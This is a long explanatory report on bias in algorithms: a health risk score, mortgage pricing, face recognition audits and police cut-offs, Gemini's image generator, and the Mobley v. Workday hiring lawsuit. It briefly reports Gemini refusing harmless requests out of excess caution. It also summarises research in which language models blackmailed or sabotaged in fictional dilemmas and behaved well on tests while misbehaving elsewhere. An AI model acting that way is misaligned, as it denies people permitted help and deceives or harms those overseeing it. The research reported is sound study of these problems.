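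No database records how much help a patient needs, but insurance claims do record costs. Sick people usually cost more, and one aim of the programmes is to save money, so the company that made the software trained it to predict a patient's total spending from the previous year's claims, without using race as an input. Predicting cost was a common choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used scores, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

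The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

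Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that problems with transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients away from doctors, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the preventive care they were offered.

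A model can predict its target equally well for two groups of patients and still fail one of them. Suppose Anna is typical of white patients and Beth of Black patients, and each has four chronic conditions. Anna sees a specialist for every condition and costs $12,000 a year. Beth works irregular shifts, misses appointments and costs $9,600. A perfect model of cost predicts exactly those amounts. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $11,000, only Anna gets a nurse. At $2,400 per condition, Beth would need a fifth condition to get Anna's score. A better algorithm for predicting cost couldn't help her, but a model that predicted the number of conditions would score the two women equally.

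Some common audits would have missed this. Black patients were sicker on average (1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2), and a fairer score would have selected more of them. But they made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so a comparison of selection rates would have suggested that the score favoured them. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would also have passed a conventional test of validity, because cost is reliable and well measured. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms and What Can Be Done* (2021), Obermeyer said that the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors had all missed the problem.

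### What a different target changed

The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised Black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients in line from each group were equally sick. This required data on how sick people later turned out to be, which isn't available when a model scores them. The procedure also never brought in sicker white patients from below the cut-off, so 46.5% is probably higher than the share even a perfect health score would produce.

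In a more realistic test, researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. One target was "avoidable costs", meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of patients in the top 3% | Share of all avoidable costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
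| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk 3%, and that group then accounted for more of the illness.

Doctors could have corrected the score when they chose whom to enrol, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised it to 26.9%.

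The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The two teams tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that engineers could repair the score, but it doesn't show how many more Black patients would have got help.

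The choice of inputs can matter too, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explores by revisiting the case. If people who live far from a hospital make fewer visits, adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but lower the scores of distant patients who are just as sick as those nearby. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified the least biased of the three targets from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. A health system could run a check of that size before buying a score.

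### Whether hospitals changed the scores they use

News reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. According to Healthcare Finance News, Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its "cost model was highly predictive of cost". Nobody had disputed that the model predicted cost well. New York's regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

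In an interview, *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer* (Williams, 2024), Obermeyer said that Optum's engineers had been glad to help, but that the company's response later "took a turn for the worse", which he attributed to its legal and risk management departments. In his written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he wrote that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that developers of many cost predictors still claimed to predict health risks or needs.

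He gave no numbers, and there seems to be no public count of how many health systems had switched by 2026. The evidence of change is scattered. Obermeyer said in 2021 that he and his colleagues had achieved similar reductions in bias with other partners. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own diagnosis-based scores and found no racial bias by Obermeyer and colleagues' definition. That suggests the problem may not affect every product, although Milliman had an interest in the result.

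Huling, Wang and colleagues studied a Medicare organisation with 76,140 patients that began using a score for how much each patient would benefit from extra help. This is closer to what such a programme needs, because a nurse may not be able to do much for the sickest patient. But the study was designed to measure savings, and people who get too little care could still be missed even if using the score leads to large savings.

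Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, also uses predicted spending to set payments to private insurers. More than $450 billion a year passes through that part of the programme, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*. Cost is a more sensible target there, since the payments are meant to cover costs. But the formula is based on past spending, so if doctors undertreated some patients, their low spending becomes part of the baseline for its predictions.

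### Higher mortgage rates at the same risk

A higher interest rate for one group doesn't by itself show that a lender is biased, because lenders charge more for riskier loans. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided this problem by studying American mortgages on which someone else bears most of the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, take on that risk for a set fee, and the Federal Housing Administration insures other loans. Apart from the fee, the risk of default gives the lender little reason to charge two borrowers different rates. Latino and Black borrowers still paid more than others with equivalent risk, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. The gap was especially large in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

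People often cite this research as evidence that algorithms discriminate less than loan officers. The claim comes from a 2019 working paper by Bartlett and colleagues, which found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $250,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $200 a year. The paper also found that FinTech lenders, which use algorithms and take applications online, discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders.

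The evidence in favor of FinTech lenders is weaker in the version published in 2022. Their gaps were similar to those of other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Removing the loan officer may sometimes reduce the disparity, but it doesn't reliably eliminate it.

### Charging people who don't shop around

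The working paper suggests two explanations for the gap. Lenders may charge more where they face little competition, or they may charge more to borrowers they identify as unlikely to compare offers. The second practice could produce a racial gap even if the lender didn't know anyone's race.

Suppose a lender can add either 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points to its costs on a $250,000 loan, for a margin of $250 or $750 a year. Its expected margin is

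$$\text{annual margin}\times\text{probability that the borrower accepts}$$

Borrowers who compare offers accept the lower rate 80% of the time and the higher rate 20% of the time, so the lender expects to earn $200 by offering the lower rate and $150 by offering the higher one. Borrowers who don't compare accept the lower rate 95% of the time and the higher rate 80% of the time, so the lender expects to earn about $238 from the lower offer and $600 from the higher one. The lender therefore offers the lower rate to borrowers who compare and the higher rate to those who don't. If 40% of white borrowers and 60% of Black borrowers don't compare, the average offer to Black borrowers will be 4 basis points higher, close to the gap that Bartlett and colleagues found for refinancing.

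Some borrowers compare fewer lenders because they have little time, few lenders nearby or a history of refusals, none of which makes their loan more expensive to provide. Bartlett and colleagues say that charging such borrowers more isn't illegal in itself but becomes illegal if it results in discrimination. Their evidence that lenders do this is indirect, because the rates fit this explanation but don't show that any lender's software estimated who would shop around. They also found in the working paper that discrimination was declining, perhaps because online applications had made it easier to compare lenders.

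Other companies can use the same calculation if they can offer each customer a different price. This doesn't always hurt poorer people, because a customer with little money may be quick to refuse a high price, and an algorithm would then offer a lower one. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that poorer households paid more when American retail chains set prices nationally. Individual prices are most likely to harm a group whose members accept high prices because they have few alternatives.

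### When better prediction helps one group more

Even a model that sets prices purely by risk can widen the gap between groups when it becomes more accurate. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage data to compare traditional models of default with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates between groups and within them.

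One possible reason a flexible model widens the gap in predicted risk between groups is that it can work out a borrower's race from other information. But the gap can also grow without any such proxy for race. Suppose the true risk of default is 2% for people with low debts, 2% for those with medium debts and 8% for those with high debts. One group has 50 people with low debts and 50 with high debts, while all 100 people in the other group have medium debts. A traditional model that can only fit a straight line predicts risks of 0.5%, 3.5% and 6.5%, which average 3.5% in both groups. A flexible model predicts the true risks, which average 5% in the first group and 2% in the second.

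Fuster and colleagues make the same point with an example in which the true risk curves upwards. People at the extremes lose from a more flexible model and those in the middle gain, so a group whose members vary more can lose on average.

On the economics website VoxEU, the researchers explain that machine learning would help disadvantaged groups get mortgages, while the unequal effects would appear in the interest rates of approved borrowers. This prediction assumes a simple model of the market, and real lenders might use the new estimates differently.

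### Who gained from the disparity

Hospitals had little to gain from the bias in the health score. The patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study were covered by risk-based contracts, under which the hospital generally bears some of the cost if its patients need more care than expected, so it could save money by preventing emergencies. Obermeyer argues that even a "totally cynical, profit-maximizing insurance company" would be wrong to predict total cost. To save money, it should look for people who get little care now but will need expensive treatment later.

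The comparison of targets partly supports him. Predicting avoidable costs instead of total costs would have put more of the avoidable costs in the top 3% and raised Black patients' share from 14.1% to 21.0%, a little over half the increase that came from predicting chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions would have captured fewer avoidable costs, so a hospital that wanted only to save money might have chosen to predict avoidable costs. The bias therefore went mostly unnoticed and probably cost hospitals money, but correcting it fully might not have paid for itself.

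The main remedy for unnoticed bias is to look for it. Obermeyer advises organisations to list all the algorithms they use, which he says most have never done, and to find out what each one predicts. He then advises them to ask whether the decision really depends on that quantity, and to test how well the algorithm predicts it in each group. None of this requires access to the model's internal workings. He also wants public insurance programmes to use their buying power to demand such tests. But since the study appeared in 2019, companies that sell cost predictors as measures of need can hardly claim not to know about the problem.

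Lenders have different incentives for refusals and for prices. A lender that refuses a reliable borrower loses the interest on that loan. Bartlett and colleagues estimated in a working paper that discrimination caused lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in FinTech lenders' approvals. The FinTech result fits Becker's argument that competition makes prejudice costly, since a lender with better software can win the customers whom others turn away.

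A lender that overcharges a reliable borrower keeps the extra interest, so it has no financial reason to stop when told about the disparity. A regulator can make the practice more expensive by enforcing fair-lending law, or less effective by helping borrowers compare offers. An audit can still help prove the disparity, but someone other than the lender has to act on the result.

In Fuster and colleagues' simulation, the lender benefits from more accurate predictions, and the disparity is a side effect. Competition would spread the new prices, because a lender that kept the old model would undercharge risky borrowers and overcharge safe ones, and would tend to lose the safe ones to its rivals. Preventing the wider gap would require a rule limiting how much every lender's interest rates can vary with predicted risk. That rule would raise rates for safer borrowers, including those who are Black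 or Hispanic.

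## Do companies correct bias under pressure, and do the corrections hold?

A lender that profits from a disparity has little reason to end it unless someone forces it to. Companies that sell face recognition have their own reason to correct bias, because errors make their product worse. Researchers have also published error rates for named products since 2018, so we can see how the companies responded.

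### An audit that named its targets

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin type. Microsoft's product misclassified none of the lighter-skinned men and 20.8% of the darker-skinned women. IBM's misclassified 0.3% and 34.7% of the same two groups, and Face++ misclassified 0.8% and 34.5%.

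A company that checked only its average error rate could easily have missed this. In IJB-A, an existing set of test photographs, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, compared with 21.3% in the new set. If Microsoft cut its error rate for these women from 20.8% to 1.5%, its overall error rate would fall by 4.1 percentage points on the new set, but by only 0.8 points on a set with IJB-A's mix of people.

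All three products did worst on darker-skinned women even in the South African pictures, which were about as sharp as the European ones. Pictures from African parliaments tended to have a lower resolution, but that probably does not explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data contained too few darker-skinned women. They could not check, because the companies' documentation did not describe the training data.

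The researchers sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii a version of the paper without the companies' names in December 2017, and published the names the following February. IBM released a new version of its system after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about six months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

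| Product | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The comparison suggests that naming a company prompts it to correct bias, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse starting point. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so it knew about the problem even though the audit hadn't targeted it. The better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, and that accuracy improved most for the group the audit had highlighted.

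The corrections made the products fairer without making them less accurate overall. Total error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, because so many of the original mistakes involved one group.

A company can also improve its result on a well-known test without improving much elsewhere. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the photographs, but the first paper described them well enough for a company to assemble its own copy. IBM did, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the auditors found, but it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident.

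To correct bias in its face recognition, IBM compiled a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs whose licences allowed reuse. The people in them had never agreed to help train face recognition. In June 2020, during protests about race and policing in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police until Congress passed a law on the subject.

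### Better matching, but still unequal

Guessing someone's sex and recognising them are different tasks, and a product can improve at one without improving at the other. NIST, the US government's standards institute, tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found differences between groups in most of them. The algorithms wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The false match rate was often highest for African American women.

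The Security Industry Association responded in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that error rates can differ by a large ratio between groups and still be very low. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was 0.1%, or one mistake in a thousand comparisons, for Black women and a tenth of that for white men.

That is reassuring when the software makes one comparison, as when someone unlocks a phone. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database. If each comparison has a probability $f$ of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ people is

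$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With 1,000 people of the same group in the database, the chance of at least one false match is about 63% for a Black woman and 10% for a white man. Police can reduce both figures by using a stricter cut-off. This calculation assumes that a search is a series of separate comparisons, which is not how some algorithms work.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a set of results last updated in March 2025, distinguishes two kinds of error. Face recognition software often fails to match two pictures of the same person because one picture is bad, for example because the photographer underexposed dark skin. False matches between different people occur even with excellent pictures, so better cameras would not solve the problem. They can arise when an algorithm was trained on too few examples of a group and gives its members similarity scores that are too high, a flaw only the supplier can fix.

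Suppliers have improved their face recognition algorithms. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from June 2026, Grother (2026) of NIST compared results on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while newer ones from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. But he also described one algorithm that still had a large gap between groups. With the same cut-off for a match worldwide, it falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men of that age. Other algorithms may have smaller gaps.

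### How British police chose a cut-off

Police in the United Kingdom use software from Cognitec to search about 19 million photographs of people they have detained. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they make around 25,000 searches a month, typically with an image from a security camera, a phone or social media. The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score, and officers see only the photographs that reach a cut-off.

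The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photographs. The database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, in which anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

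| Cut-off | Found the right person | Wrong person, white men | Wrong person, Black men | Wrong person, white women | Wrong person, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women at certain settings. That ratio comes from a cut-off of 0.80, and it is very imprecise because the rate for white women was close to zero. Lowering the cut-off to 0.70 reduces the ratio to less than five but widens the gap between the two rates from about 10 percentage points to nearly 57. Comparing only the ratios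 would make the lower cut-off seem fairer, even though it returned the wrong person in far more searches for Black women.

The strictest cut-off, 0.90, removed the false positives but not the differences between racial groups. The software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. Missed matches might help a guilty Black suspect, but they would hurt the family of a missing Black person, since police also use the system to identify people who are missing or dead.

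A false positive mainly affects someone whose photograph is already in the database, who may become a suspect because they resemble a stranger the police are looking for. Who is wrongly matched therefore depends partly on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a cut-off of 0.70 as though police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women's share of the top wrong matches fell from 37% to 9%, but they accounted for only about 1% of those arrests, so they were still heavily over-represented.

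These rates would differ in real searches. The police database has a different mix of people and about a hundred times as many photographs, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. Crime-scene pictures are also often worse than the volunteers' photographs.

Police leaders raised the cut-off to reduce the bias, but Liberty Investigates found that they reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, so many of the lost leads probably pointed to the wrong people. Some would have been right, because a blurred picture of the right person can also get a low score.

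The Home Office and the police refused to say which cut-off they now use, but the Home Office said the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

The public learned about the bias slowly. Home Office minister Jones (2026) said in *Police* that the department received the first findings in March 2024 and that ministers heard about the bias that October. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, said she was disappointed that nobody had told the office earlier.

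By then the Home Office had bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of cut-offs at which the new algorithm found the right person every time and never returned a wrong one, so there was no difference between groups. Differences reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter setting, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. A better algorithm lets police choose a fair cut-off, but they still have to choose it and check that it also works on poor-quality pictures.

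The Home Office said that trained staff and an investigator must compare the faces themselves and look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test how well they do these checks, and American police have sometimes done them badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant. Without the number of searches, the count of arrests can't be turned into an error rate.

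### Gemini's historical pictures

Google reacted much faster in February 2024, when its chatbot Gemini began drawing racially varied versions of people from history. DailyAI's *Google pulls Gemini's image generator feature after controversial results* (2024) lists America's Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as examples. Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from drawing people about three weeks after introducing the feature.

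The company had been trying to avoid a real fault. An image generator can draw almost every software developer as white and every nurse as a woman, as Bianchi and colleagues had found with Stable Diffusion. One way to correct this is to vary the people in every picture. This makes the pictures more representative when a user asks for "a nurse", because the request doesn't specify race or sex. But a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" has already specified the person's race. A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention race, though the historical setting largely determines it.

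A correction that treats these requests alike will do well on the first and fail on the others, but it could still pass the developer's tests. Suppose a company checks its generator with 200 prompts, all for present-day occupations. The generator could produce a perfect mix on every one and still draw Black soldiers in Hitler's army, because none of the prompts would test whether it adds variety only when appropriate.

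In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) admitted that some of Gemini's images were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes, which Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes. Google's tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests. According to 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation 'wrong'*, the company did not want Gemini to create inaccurate historical images or refuse to draw any particular group.

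Both sides of the argument about correction can cite this case. Critics can point out that Google put variety ahead of accuracy without telling users. Engineers can reply that the correction needed to be more precise, since removing it would have brought back images of only white developers. Google's explanation of what went wrong supports the engineers, but it comes from the company at fault and does not show how well later image generators handle the problem. Testing that would require all three kinds of prompt, scored by different standards, because an even mix would be right for "a nurse" but wrong for the Founding Fathers.

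### Whether trained-in corrections reach untested cases

Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they train a model to behave better, because they can't train it on every situation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such training at Anthropic carries over to new situations. It covers misbehaviour in general, such as blackmail and sabotage by a model in a fictional dilemma, and does not measure bias between groups.

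Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training it on rewritten examples in which the model also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

A different kind of training did as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In its examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, so nothing pushed the model itself to misbehave. This training also improved behaviour most in a broader set of checks. Training directly on cases like the test could produce excellent test results while the model still misbehaved elsewhere. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing people in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations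 than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text in situations unlike its later training. If the same is true of group bias, a model trained to give equal answers about two names could still treat people unequally when the cue is a dialect or a salary. The dialect prejudice that survived preference training fits this explanation. So do Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, in which models that treated candidates almost equally stopped doing so when the prompt became more realistic. But neither study compared training on narrow examples with training on reasons, so it is only a guess that teaching a model why discrimination is wrong would work better.

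A correction might also wear off when a company trains the model further. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training on documents about good conduct lasted through later training, but that later training was also meant to make the model less harmful. Later training for an unrelated purpose, such as writing code, is a harder test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which covers another attempt to correct general misbehaviour, says the researchers did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks. A company that has corrected a bias should therefore test for it again after each major update, including with some cases that its engineers have not seen.

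### When correction pays

Publicity seems to work best when outsiders can see the fault, buyers suffer from it, and critics can name the supplier. Gemini met all three conditions, since anyone could share its absurd pictures, the people who received them were Google's own users, and the product was clearly Google's. The companies audited in *Gender Shades* had a further reason to act, because the audit compared them with their competitors and buyers could see which ones had improved.

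Companies can then advertise fairness. In Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, Idemia claims nearly identical false match rates across groups in NIST's tests. This is the company's own reading of the results, but a supplier would be unlikely to make the claim unless it expected buyers to care.

British police were a less demanding buyer. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that they were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was available. Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. If so, the police had not installed a correction their supplier had already made. A false match wastes some of an officer's time, while the person in the photograph may face an investigation. The police soon abandoned a stricter cut-off for matches because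 it produced fewer leads. The replacement algorithm was supposed to be fairer without losing leads, which made it much easier to accept.

The police case also suggests that something other than a scandal can prompt a correction. The Home Office commissioned the test itself in late 2023, and public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider equality. Because of that duty, it looked for the fault and bought new software, but the old software was not withdrawn quickly.

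Regulators may have to apply pressure when the people an AI system harms are not the ones who buy it. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched. The Federation of American Scientists reports that false positives were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its shops for five years.

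Optum's work on its health score suggests that publicity has limits even when all three conditions hold. Optum helped researchers test a less biased version, but Obermeyer said five years later that many similar scores were still in use. A patient who never gets a nurse has no picture of the error to share, and a hospital can't detect the bias without comparing its scores with its medical records.

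These are also cases that became famous, so the evidence omits any biases that companies repaired before the public noticed and any complaints they ignored that never reached a newspaper. It is therefore more useful for identifying what makes a correction more likely than for estimating how often companies make one.

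## Who decides what counts as fair

Someone rejected by a hiring program may not know that a program was involved, and has no obvious example of bias to show the public. Such people depend on courts, lawmakers and government agencies, which first have to decide what counts as unfair. American institutions have disagreed. A federal court in California was letting job applicants sue over unequal results that may have been unintentional, while the federal government was abandoning cases of that kind.

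### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use its screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. His résumé mentions Morehouse College and the year he graduated, 1995, from which software could infer his race and age.

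Mobley sued Workday on 21 February 2023, according to the court records in Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 19 January 2024 the court dismissed the case because he had not adequately explained how a software company could be responsible for employers' decisions, but it let him amend his complaint. On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part of the amended complaint to proceed.

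Lin gave her reasons in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Federal law forbids discrimination by employers and by "any agent of" an employer. Lin held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. By contrast, a spreadsheet vendor is not an agent when an employer uses its software to filter out everyone over 40, because the software is not involved in deciding whom to hire.

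At the hearing, Lin had asked about a supplier whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination, which would leave nobody liable if the supplier couldn't be liable either.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. Under the precedents she followed, a company can know that a practice harms a group without intending the harm. The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. Disparate impact law is consistent with the view that unequal results can follow from ordinary business decisions, but it doesn't treat those results as inevitable. Nor are they always unlawful, because a company can try to justify the practice.

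### What the applicants have shown

To win, the applicants have to identify a specific practice, show that a protected group is at a significant disadvantage, and show that the practice caused it. In 2024 they only had to make this plausible, because at that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true. Lin inferred the disadvantage mainly from Mobley's 100 rejections. She inferred the cause from their number and timing, his claims about biased training data, and the research he cited on biased algorithms. His reference to Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool also helped to make the claim against Workday plausible.

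A long run of rejections is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, repeats figures that the applicants took from a Workday witness, of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But the chance varies by applicant and job, and someone with a 2% chance each time has a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections. With so many applications a year, many people will have such a run even if the software is fair. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show why the software rejected it. The software could have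 been applying an employer's own rule, such as a required licence.

Lin applied another lenient standard in the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025). Four more applicants over 40 had joined Mobley. Each had sent hundreds of applications and been rejected almost every time. They wanted to bring the age claim as a collective action, which people in a similar position can choose to join. Workday objected that it did not recommend applicants, but its own answers to the applicants' lawyers described a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the group could be that large because the applicants had plausibly accused Workday of discriminating against that many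 people.

The only effect of Lin's decision was to let Mobley notify other applicants and invite them to join. She had decided that everyone in the group raised the same question about the software, but not that it put older people at a disadvantage. According to the order, Workday could ask her to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence, and she would then review the record more strictly. In July 2025 she widened the group to include people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product from a company Workday had bought the year before.

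In 2026 Workday tried to end the age claim by arguing that the federal age discrimination act allows employees, but not applicants, to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have read the act that way, but Lin rejected the argument on 6 March (HR Dive, 2026). Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, complained that other commentators had made too much of the ruling, which she summed up as "not much, carry on". She was right that it did not decide any facts, but a win for Workday would have ended the claim, which 15,000 people later joined. The claim may still fail, because the appeals court that covers California has not ruled on the question. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

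She also let the applicants use California's discrimination law, including those who live in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain her reasoning in the order of 22 June 2026. The applicants say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the alleged wrong took place in California, wherever the applicant was. If this reading stands, California's standard could apply to much of the hiring software Americans encounter, because many of the companies that make it are in the state.

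The same order allowed a claim about proxies. In March Lin had dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint did not explain how software could have put her at a disadvantage. In the new version, the applicants allege that hiring tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or gaps that fit a course of treatment. Bussing had doubted that screening tools could reveal cancer or asthma, but they may not need to. As with Prince and Schwarcz's life insurer, a proxy can be useful to a model even if the model never identifies what the proxy stands for. A penalty for gaps in employment would fall on people who had been ill, whether or not the software could identify the illness. The applicants still have to show that Workday's tools contain such a penalty.

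### Who holds the evidence

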